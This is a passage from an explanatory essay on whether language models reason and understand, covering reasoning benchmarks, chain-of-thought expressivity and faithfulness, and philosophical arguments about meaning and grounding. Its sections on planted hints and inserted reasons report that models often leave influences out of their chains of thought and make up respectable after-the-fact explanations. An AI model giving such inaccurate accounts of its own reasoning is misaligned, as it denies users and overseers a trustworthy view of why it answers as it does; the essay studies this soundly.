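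In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that Apple's results were wrong. He blamed a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models and said that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem. However, he described no retest and added that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Utsho and colleagues tested GPT-5 Pro but not GPT-5.5, so their study can't confirm or refute his claim. Bubeck also has a stake in the answer, since he promotes OpenAI's reasoning models to scientists. His claim is still plausible, given how well newer reasoning models follow long chains of simple links.

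If it is true, the collapse was not a fixed limit of language models, though the newer models might reason the same way as the older ones and just make fewer mistakes per move. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab got results similar to Apple's, says that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever one calls it. The tested models did not meet that standard, even when they had the method.

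### People fail in similar ways

Few people could write down 255 Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake, and nobody would take an error at move 40 as proof that they cannot think. Comparing people with models is fairer on short problems, where length and boredom cannot explain people's mistakes.

The argument "All birds have lungs. Sparrows have lungs. Therefore, sparrows are birds" is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that cats are birds. Many people accept it anyway because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this belief bias, and Millière and Buckner cite a 1983 study by Evans and colleagues that found it in people's judgements of syllogisms.

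Familiar content can also help. In the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel, it has an even number on the other side". The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people miss the 7. If the cards instead show drinks and ages (beer, cola, 25 and 16), and the logically identical rule is that beer drinkers must be adults, most people correctly choose beer and 16.

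Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in language models in 2024. The models were more accurate when logic and common sense agreed, and less confident on problems that took people longer. Wu and colleagues got similar results with altered premises. Models were right more often when the premises were true in the real world, and tended to judge a conclusion by its plausibility.

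These parallels, like Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday scenarios, show that a content-related mistake is poor evidence of a lack of reasoning. But they don't establish that models and people reach their answers in the same way. Models learn from human writing, which contains human mistakes, so a model could reproduce the pattern of mistakes without the mental process behind it.

People and models may also differ in how much extra time helps them correct mistakes. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse in base nine if they had to hurry, but could get it right with enough time to think and revise, though they didn't test this on people. Step-by-step prompts, which give models more computing time, at first brought only modest gains. Reasoning models gain a great deal from extra computing time on some tasks, so the difference between people and models is smaller than it was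 in 2023.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied models' correct answers to visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked models for the rule as well as the finished grid. According to Quanta Magazine, reasoning models did very well on puzzles of this kind while using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

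Suppose, for example, that in every pair the largest shape turns red and also happens to touch the left edge. "Colour the largest shape" and "colour the shape on the left edge" both fit. If the new grid contains the same coincidence, both rules produce the right answer, so a test that checks only the grid can't distinguish them. The rules would give different answers if someone moved the largest shape away from the edge.

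A model can therefore succeed on new puzzles by using a feature that their author overlooked, even if the grids never appeared in any training text. This kind of shortcut is different from memorisation, and keeping the test questions secret does not prevent it.

Asking a model for the rule gives information that a score cannot, but the stated rule is also generated text, and the model may have found the grid in some other way. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the 1 though it hadn't. Changing the puzzle so that the two rules lead to different grids would be a stronger test, because it doesn't rely on the model's account.

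### Problems that nobody had solved

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four such pairs, since the diagonals are longer than 1. Squeezing the square into a diamond until one diagonal also has length 1 gives five, the most possible for four points. For large n, the problem had remained unsolved for decades.

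The problem was unsolved, so the model can't have recited a solution. It is also unlikely to have used a shortcut like those in the visual puzzles. A wrong rule can produce the right grid by coincidence, but a proof is correct only if each step follows from the ones before, and other mathematicians can check every step. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model worked without Lean, a program that verifies proofs automatically, so such software can't explain the result either.

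Other successes are harder to interpret. Reasoning models have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its problems are new each year, but they resemble earlier ones, and people know in advance that a solution exists. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. Only the improvements are certain to be new, because the rediscovered solutions already existed.

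A single success shows that a model can do something, but not how often. The unit distance result would mean something different if the same model had failed on a thousand comparable problems rather than two. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to choose the problems and the computing budget in advance and publish the failures as well.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on AI planning at Arizona State University, accepts that the results are real. He still suspects that the models work mainly by approximate retrieval, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He argues that mathematics and programming suit this approach because a proof or program is either right or wrong, so developers can reward every success in training. A model may then learn what productive steps look like without acquiring a general method. On this view, good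 results in mathematics don't guarantee good results in fields such as history or law, where answers are harder to check.

Retrieval in this sense involves much more than reciting text. A model may find a useful technique in one field, adapt it to another and combine it with others until a proof is complete. This is much of what mathematicians do, since they also build on known techniques. If approximate retrieval includes all of this, the claim that models rely on it is as hard to refute as the claim that everything they do is pattern matching, unless its supporters name in advance a kind of problem that retrieval can't solve. The mechanism matters less to some people than to others. Bubeck says he aims to build models that speed up research, whereas Mitchell wants models to reach the right answer for the right reason, so that people can trust them on questions people can't check.

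The program that drew straight lines between stored squares was nearly right for 2.5 but far off for 10, which is clearly further from the numbers in its table. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far the unit distance problem is from the proofs in a model's training text. The model that solved it can't have retrieved a stored answer, but it is unclear whether it applied general methods or adapted many familiar arguments, and how different those two processes would be.

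## Is the written chain of thought the model's thinking?

Chains of thought often contain remarks such as "wait a minute" and "aha", like those of a person solving a problem aloud. Someone who calls this text the model's thinking may mean that writing it improves the answer, that its steps cause the answer, or that it accurately describes how the model reached the answer. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a pupil who copies an answer from a neighbour and then fills in the working has written steps that neither caused the answer nor describe where it came from.

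There is strong evidence that writing out steps improves models' answers. Some steps change the answer, but many make hardly any difference. Models often leave out things that influenced their answers, so chains of thought are incomplete reports of how models reach them.

### Why writing steps helps

Suppose five cards lie in the order ABCDE, and someone swaps the cards in two positions, four times in a row:

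1. Positions 1 and 2: BACDE
2. Positions 2 and 3: BCADE
3. Positions 3 and 5: BCEDA
4. Positions 1 and 5: ACEDB

Each line depends on the one before. A transformer works on all the tokens of a prompt at once, but each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If a model with 61 layers followed one swap per layer, it would run out of layers at the 62nd swap.

A network could save layers by merging neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then merging those, and so on. That takes only 6 rounds for 64 swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the network's number of layers is fixed. If a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory is right, no method avoids this problem, so every network has some chains of swaps that are too long for it.

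Writing out the steps removes the limit, because once the model has written "BACDE", those tokens enter the first layer of the next forward pass, which only has to apply one more swap. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to combine long series of rearrangements of five items. The models solved the task well when they wrote out the steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

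Written steps also give a model more information during training, which could have explained the improvement. To check this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without reading them back in as text. These models did much worse, so the advantage came largely from using the written results.

How much a transformer gains depends on how many steps it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for inputs of n tokens:

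| Written steps allowed | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that suit a fixed number of parallel rounds |
| About log n | About 10 | Little more, and they found no concrete problem where it helps |
| About n | About 1,000 | Tracking anything with a fixed number of states, such as the five cards |
| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Whether any route connects two places in a network of one-way streets |
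| Any fixed power of n | 1,000 to that power | Every problem that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of n |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, if there is no limit on the number of steps. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Some also rely on unproven conjectures and on small changes to the standard design. But they explain why a model with fixed weights and a fixed number of layers can solve some problems step by step that it can't solve in a single step.

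Mathematicians have shown that a fixed number of parallel rounds is enough for long multiplication, although it seems to be another such problem. Written steps still help models multiply in practice, mainly by storing numbers. When *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from the written working, accuracy changed little. A model multiplied two five-digit numbers even more accurately when it stored each intermediate number in a single special token that no reader could interpret. *State over Tokens* (2025) generalises this idea and proposes that researchers treat reasoning tokens as the stored state of a computation, rather than as English sentences.

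### Dots instead of words

If a chain of thought helps only by giving the network more calculations to do, its words shouldn't matter. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this by replacing the written steps with a row of dots.

A dot enters the first layer as the same vector whatever the network has just computed, so it can't carry a result back to that layer as "BACDE" does. But it adds another position where the network can calculate, and later positions can use the result through attention. Dots therefore let a network do more calculations in parallel, but not more steps one after another. In theory, they can help with some problems but can't replace written steps for chains of swaps of any length.

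The researchers chose a task that suits parallel work. Given a list of two-digit codes, the model had to say whether any three had first digits that add up to a multiple of 10 and second digits that do too. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A network can use each dot to add one pair of codes, then check all the pairs for a matching third code.

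A transformer with 34 million weights reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that split the task into independent sums. Training on solutions in which later steps built on earlier ones was not enough. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, two commercial models of the time, gained nothing from dots on ordinary tests.

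Some larger models now benefit from dots without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots or counting sequences between a question and the place for its answer. They tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models:

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
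| Solve linked equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve linked equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |
| Add a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |

The researchers used the logit lens to look for intermediate results. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, one number tended to appear at the first few dots and the other at later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled both facts but failed to add them.

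To test whether the model used what it had computed at the dots, the researchers copied the stored keys and values from those positions into a run with a different fact, such as another person's age. The answer that fitted the copied fact rose, on average, from 96th to 11th among the possible next tokens, but the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases. The dots therefore influenced the answer without fully determining it.

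Language models can take several steps towards an answer without writing any of them down, so a step missing from a chain of thought doesn't show that the model skipped it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, did this when it got from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

### Training on the wrong steps

Dots contain no information about a problem. Steps that solve a different problem look informative but are irrelevant. *Beyond Semantics*, a 2025 paper by Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Subbarao Kambhampati's group, found that such steps can help just as much.

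The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The written steps in the training data came from A*, a standard search program. For each square, A* adds the number of moves needed to reach it and the fewest moves that could lead from there to the goal. It always explores the square with the lowest total next. A* keeps a complete record of its search, so the researchers could check every step a model wrote, which is rarely possible with English text.

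One model trained only on mazes and their solutions. Another also received the correct A* record for each maze, and a third received records that belonged to other mazes:

| Training examples | Correct paths | Correct paths preceded by a valid search record |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Records from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The third model wrote searches that had nothing to do with the maze, yet it usually gave a correct path. In a second experiment with a different type of maze, the model with irrelevant records reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for the model with correct records. Reinforcement learning later raised the accuracy of the model with correct records to 89.1% as well, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

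The group concludes that written steps help for some reason other than what they mean to a reader. The evidence supports this well for these mazes. The irrelevant records may have worked like dots, giving the network more positions to calculate in. The result doesn't show that a model trained on correct steps ignores them, because training on irrelevant steps may produce a different method. The models were also small and trained for a single task, although the researchers report largely consistent results with a pretrained model of 8 billion weights.

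### How much each step matters

To find out what role the steps play in a finished reasoning model, researchers can change one step at a time. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, slightly altered the numbers in a step. They then stopped the chain of thought, added "The final result is" and measured how the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with altered numbers in those steps too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

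score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.89 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. The second test is included because a step can seem useless when earlier text already contains the same information.

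On a standard set of mathematics problems, many steps scored 0.005 or less, meaning they made almost no difference. The share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, and some were passages in which the model seemed to check its work. In one example, the model wrote a wrong number and then a correct check, but it did not use the check and gave the wrong answer.

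The remaining steps did matter. Accuracy fell quickly when the researchers removed the highest-scoring steps from Nemotron's chains of thought, but hardly changed when they removed the lowest-scoring half. The useful and useless steps were mixed together, so a reader can't tell them apart by their position.

A step can get a low score even if the model used it. If the model notices a wrong number and recalculates it, it will give the same answer as before. The share of useless steps may also be lower on harder problems, because a model has little need for steps when it can solve a problem almost immediately.

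Text in the chain can also have a very large effect on the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 questions had one item, such as Albert Einstein, that appeared in nearly every list. They then added a sentence to the chain of thought giving a reason to leave that item out, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence itself. Across models and types of reason, the share of lists that included the item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%.

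An explicit decision to leave out a name is easy to follow, so we can infer little from this result about the steps of a mathematical argument. But the result rules out the view that models always choose their answer first and then write the chain of thought only for show.

### Planted hints

A chain of thought could influence the answer and still be a poor report, because it may omit other influences. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions that influence.

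In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 newer and older open models, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

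The higher figures are not enough to show that models now report their reasoning more honestly, because the two studies tested mostly different models and the results depend on how mentions are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases using three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rate also varies with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to someone's opinion. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

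Reasoning models do better than ordinary ones on such tests. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models without reasoning training rarely mentioned a planted cue, and that reasoning models mentioned it more often, but at rates that varied greatly with the kind of cue.

In the hint tests, a model doesn't need to write down what influences it, because it can read "C" in the prompt and favour that answer within a single forward pass. With a long chain of swaps, the model has to store the intermediate arrangements somewhere, and the text is the obvious place. Brauer and colleagues cite a similar argument by Emmons and colleagues, who expect chains of thought to be more informative on tasks that a model can't solve without them. A chain of thought may therefore record a difficult calculation well but reveal little about why the model chose one of two plausible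 answers.

Explanations that a model gives after its answer are even less reliable. Young searched for keywords that refer to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Hao and colleagues asked their models why Einstein was missing from the list. When the inserted reason was mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name, the three models gave it as their reason in 14%, 35% and 71% of cases. When the inserted reason was a declared hatred of humans, they gave it in 1%, 5% and 18%. Otherwise they usually made up a respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was also an after-the-fact explanation.

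### Memory aid or reasoning in words

Kambhampati explains these findings with his idea of approximate retrieval. In his view, the written steps don't describe a process of reasoning. They fill the prompt with text that makes a suitable answer more likely, much as a person might mumble related words to jog their memory. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, express this as a formula. For a task T, there may be some additional text A such that

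P(the model solves T when given T + A) > P(the model solves T when given T alone)

Reinforcement learning teaches the model to produce a chain of thought but does not require it to make sense to a reader. DeepSeek's experience with R1 is consistent with this. An early version mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought, and its answers became less accurate when the company trained it to write readable English.

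The formula alone can't settle the question, because sound reasoning is also text that makes a right answer more likely. The two accounts differ over whether correct steps help because they are correct. In the maze experiments, correctness made no difference. But in a chain of swaps, the text has to record the current arrangement in some form, and a wrong arrangement would lead to a wrong answer.

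Kambhampati also told Quanta Magazine that, given how LLMs are trained, it would be much harder for a model to describe its reasoning step by step than to guess the solution. This is a good argument against the idea that a model first works out the answer internally and then describes how, but not against the idea that it reasons by writing. For the small transformers that combined rearrangements, writing each step was far easier than giving the result at once.

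Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model that solved the unit distance problem "is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone can look at its chain of thought because OpenAI has released it. But OpenAI released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of Codex, another of the company's models. Mathematicians can use the summary to check whether the argument is sound, but they can't tell from it which steps the model needed or what else the original chain of thought contained.

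OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. Outside researchers therefore run most of these experiments on open models, which may work differently from the strongest ones. They cannot test Bubeck's or Kambhampati's claim on the model that produced the proof. A summary can also differ from the chain of thought, and the chain of thought can differ from the computation inside the network. In an experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, people who saw a chain of thought or a summary of it trusted the answer more, whether it was right or wrong.

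### People's reports about themselves

People are often wrong about the causes of their own choices. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in a 1977 paper. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the one they thought was best. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position.

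This is very similar to a model leaving Einstein out because of an inserted sentence and then giving the coverage of more fields as its reason. In both cases, something influences a choice, and the explanation afterwards gives plausible reasons instead. The model may have learned this kind of explanation from people, since its training text is full of such explanations.

The parallel is weaker for the chain of thought itself, because the model writes it before the answer and then uses it as input. It is more like the working in a written calculation than a shopper's explanation. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper depends on the partial results, and a mistake in one usually makes the answer wrong. But people can also remember things they haven't written down, while a language model starts each forward pass with only the text so far and a cache that it could rebuild from that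 text. Written steps can therefore be a larger part of a model's problem-solving than of a person's.

The shoppers in the stocking study didn't know why they preferred one pair, but nobody concludes that they weren't thinking. An inaccurate chain of thought is equally weak evidence that a model doesn't think. A convincing one is also weak evidence that it does, since a model can write plausible steps that make no difference to its answer.

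## Can a system trained on text understand what words mean?

A language model that writes "lemons are sour" has never tasted a lemon. If it was trained only on text, everything it has learned about lemons comes from what people wrote about them. Writing "lemons are sour" in a chain of thought may still affect the model's answer, but it could do so even if the word "lemon" meant nothing to the model.

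Text contains a lot of information about how "lemon" relates to other words, and there is a good case that the word refers to lemons when a model writes it. Whether this amounts to understanding depends on what meaning requires. There are three well-known arguments that it does not, each based on a different premise about meaning.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to some researchers' claim that programs literally understood the short stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger is burnt. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include this detail.

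Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. If a story describes a guest drinking tea and a question asks what she put in it, he might hand back 柠檬, the Chinese word for "lemon", without any idea that it names a fruit. His argument has four steps:

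1. A program specifies only how to handle symbols according to their form.
2. A person could carry out any such program for Chinese without understanding Chinese.
3. If running the right program were enough for understanding, that person would understand Chinese.
4. Running a program is therefore never enough for understanding.

An LLM works with numbers instead of a rulebook, but a person could also do its multiplications on paper. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note that Searle's criticism targets neural networks as well as programs with explicit rules.

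The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not know what 柠檬 means. Someone could reply that a second system inside him understands Chinese. Searle says the only reason to believe this is that the man gives good answers, and whether good answers prove understanding is the point in dispute. He adds that, by that standard, his stomach might understand something too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

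Searle's answer assumes that a person understands whatever any part of him understands, which isn't obvious. A person's immune system can recognise a virus that the person has never heard of. Searle would probably call this "recognition" a metaphor, as he does when people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but he would then need a separate argument that the Chinese system's understanding is also a metaphor. Intuition is also a poor guide to a task of this scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights for each token, so at one multiplication per second the man would need about 1,550 years to produce one token. The systems reply blocks Searle's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the system understands anything.

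Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He argues that brains understand because of their physical and chemical powers, and that an artificial device with the same powers could understand too, but that simulating those powers would not be enough. He imagines the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes that copies every connection in a Chinese speaker's brain, and says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. The argument therefore depends on the premise that handling a word correctly is not the same as knowing what it means. Searle leaves the question of which physical powers produce understanding to future research, so his account provides no test that anyone could run on a model.

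### Learning a language from a dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up 柠檬 leads to more characters, whose definitions lead to still more. Harnad explains that people who decipher ancient languages manage something similar because they already have a first language and experience of the world, and that someone with neither could never get started.

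Harnad's argument concerns symbol systems, in which explicit rules combine symbols with arbitrary shapes. People can interpret the symbols, but in his view this gives them meaning only as words in a book have it, through the reader. His argument depends on the premise that a symbol has meaning for the system itself only if it connects to something other than more symbols.

Unlike Searle, Harnad proposed a way to build such a connection into a machine. The machine would need two kinds of sensory representation. One preserves the shape that a lemon casts on the retina, which is enough to notice that two lemons look different. The other keeps only the features that distinguish lemons from limes and tennis balls, which the machine needs to name them. Once it has learned some words this way, it can learn others from descriptions, just as a person who knows lemons can learn what a citron is from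 the sentence "A citron is like a large lemon with a thick rind". The machine could therefore learn most of its vocabulary from text, as long as it learned some words through its senses.

Harnad's argument doesn't apply directly to LLMs, because he holds that neural networks are not symbol systems. He suggested that networks could learn the features that distinguish one category from another. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem returns in a new form. The vector for "lemon" is not arbitrary, since training shapes it according to the contexts in which the word appears. But those contexts consist of other tokens, so a text-only model seems stuck in "a carousel of numbers, rather than symbols".

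### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment designed with language models in mind. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. If one of them reports finding a lemon tree, the octopus might reply "Lucky you, squeeze some on the fish", even though it has never encountered a lemon.

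Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across. The octopus receives only the expressions. They argue that "reconstructing [the intents] from the forms alone is hopeless", and that a learner with access only to form therefore cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller's original version also predicts that the octopus will fail when an islander asks how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never perceived the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave this out of their version, since LLMs often answer such questions plausibly. The models' success counts against the prediction and suggests that text carries more information about physical objects than Bender and Koller expected. It doesn't count against their definition of meaning by intent, because someone who accepts that definition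 can agree that a model's advice about lemons is excellent and still say that the model means nothing by it, unless it has intentions. The next section discusses whether a model can have attitudes such as intentions and beliefs.

These debates use the word "grounding" for several different connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, which look like this for "lemon":

| Kind of grounding | What "lemon" connects to | In a model trained only on text |
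|---|---|---|
| Relational | Other words, such as "sour" and "fruit" | Present |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about lemons | Present with a database, and arguably in the weights |
| Sensorimotor | The look, smell and feel of lemons | Absent |
| Communicative | What two speakers have settled on in conversation | Disputed |
| Referential | Lemons themselves | Disputed |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents, can solve the problem of how words in a system get their meaning. Sensorimotor grounding, which Harnad recommends, links one representation inside a system to another. Linking the word "lemon" to a mental image of a lemon doesn't explain what makes the image represent a lemon.

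### Meaning as a place among other words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) question whether reference is so important to meaning. According to Millière and Buckner, Piantadosi and Hill point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although neither clearly refers to anything in the world. On their view, a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. Understanding "lemon" means being able to infer that a lemon is a fruit, that it will make tea sour and that it is not a vehicle. People rely on these connections when they write, so a model can learn them from text.

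A simple calculation shows how text can reveal such relations. It relies on an idea from the linguistics of the 1950s, which Schüle (2024) describes in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Suppose we count how often three words occur near "juice" and near "engine", and get (8, 1) for "lemon", (4, 0) for "lime" and (1, 8) for "lorry". A common measure of similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths:

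similarity(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

For "lemon" and "lime", this gives 32 / (8.06 × 4) ≈ 0.99. For "lemon" and "lorry", it gives 16 / (8.06 × 8.06) ≈ 0.25. The one occurrence of "lemon" near "engine" might come from an American complaining about a faulty car, which is also called a lemon. In an LLM, a word's vector also depends on its context, so "lemon" gets different vectors when it means the fruit and when it means the car.

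One objection is that this account makes the meaning of each word depend on its connections to all the others, which philosophers call holism. Someone who learns that lemons are a cross between citrons and bitter oranges has changed the role of "lemon", and with it the roles of "citron", "orange" and every word connected to them. Two people with slightly different beliefs would then never mean quite the same thing by any word. Supporters can answer that the roles only need to be similar, but then they have to explain how similar they must be.

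The other main objection is that words' roles don't determine what makes a sentence true. An island's language could differ from English only because "lemon" and "lime" have swapped meanings, as have "yellow" and "green" and any other words that would give the difference away. Both communities could write exactly the same texts, including "Lemons are yellow", which would be about lemons in English and limes on the island. Models trained on the two sets of texts would be identical, so the link between "lemon" and the actual fruit has to come from something other than the relations between words. The example doesn't suggest that models confuse the two fruits, because a perfect swap would be very hard to arrange when lemons and limes also differ in price, season and recipes.

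Millière and Buckner also note that Ned Block, whose theory of meaning Piantadosi and Hill draw on, required conceptual roles to connect sensory inputs with behaviour, and that a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. It is unclear, too, whether statistical links are the same as inferences. A person who calls something a lemon is committed to its being a fruit and is wrong if it isn't, whereas a model may only assign a high probability to the word "fruit".

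### Reference through other speakers

A language model's word "lemon" may be connected to the fruit through the people who wrote the training text. In the 1970s and 1980s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word can refer to something through a chain of use. People give a thing a name, others learn the name from them, and later speakers refer to the same thing even if they know little about it. A child who thinks that lemons are unripe oranges is still talking about lemons, even though she is wrong about them.

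Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply this to language models. According to Millière and Buckner, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things in the world if the model counts as part of a linguistic community with the right chains of use. People who handled lemons wrote about them, and the model learned the word from their texts. If it writes "Lemons grow underground", that is a false statement about lemons, not a meaningless string. This account also solves the island problem. The two models would be identical, but their words would refer to different fruits because the models learned them from different communities.

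In Kripke's version, a speaker must intend to use a name for the same thing as the person she learned it from, a condition that models may not meet. Someone who names her cat Lemon is using a word she learned from others, but she doesn't intend it to refer to the fruit. If a model has no intentions, it is unclear what makes its "lemon" refer to lemons.

Millière and Buckner summarise several ways philosophers have suggested to avoid this problem. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can take the place of an intention, since developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp (2025) drops the condition and holds that mechanical repetition can be enough for words to have meaning. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) compare models to cultural technologies whose output takes its meaning from the human text it is derived from. Similarly, the word "lemon" on a photocopied recipe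 still means lemon, although the photocopier has no intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own view, which is that models seem able to coin names. Suppose a model draws a lemon out of keyboard characters, names the bump at one end "the snib" and uses that word correctly from then on. No earlier writer used "snib" for this bump, so the model can't have inherited the reference. Lederman and Mahowald respond that if the most workable explanation of a model's behaviour involves beliefs and intentions, then the model has them, including the intention to name the bump. Pepp suggests a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind, which comes before language. Both proposals attribute a mental capacity to the model that a photocopier lacks.

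The account based on chains of use convincingly explains what a model's words refer to, but this kind of reference doesn't require understanding. A printed recipe refers to lemons without understanding them. Borg (2025) accepts that a model's sentences inherit meaning from the linguistic community but denies that the model has what agency or conscious understanding would require. We can therefore accept that a model's "lemon" means lemon without deciding whether the model understands the word.

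### A job acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for meaning inside the model instead of in its output. They rely on the theory from the section on world models, in which a signal in a frog's brain stands for flies because evolution preserved it for catching them. In the same way, an internal state of a model would represent lemons if it met two conditions:

1. **Information.** The state reliably carries information about lemons.
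2. **Function.** A process of selection has preserved the state because it carries that information.

A text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly, because lemons affect what people write about them, and that text affects the model's activations. The second condition is harder to meet. Pretraining preserves whatever helps to predict tokens, so the only function it seems to give an internal state is predicting which words follow "lemon". In the proposed solution that Millière and Buckner describe, post-training can select for a function that concerns the world, especially when it uses human preferences.

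Suppose a user asks how to keep a sliced apple from browning, and the model produces two answers, one recommending lemon juice and the other warm milk. Raters who know that lemon juice works prefer the first answer. Training then strengthens the internal states that led to it, and it does so because of how lemon juice affects apples. If those states later lead the model to recommend lemon juice for cleaning marble, which the acid damages, they have failed to perform their function. On this account, the model has an internal state that is about lemons and can be wrong about them.

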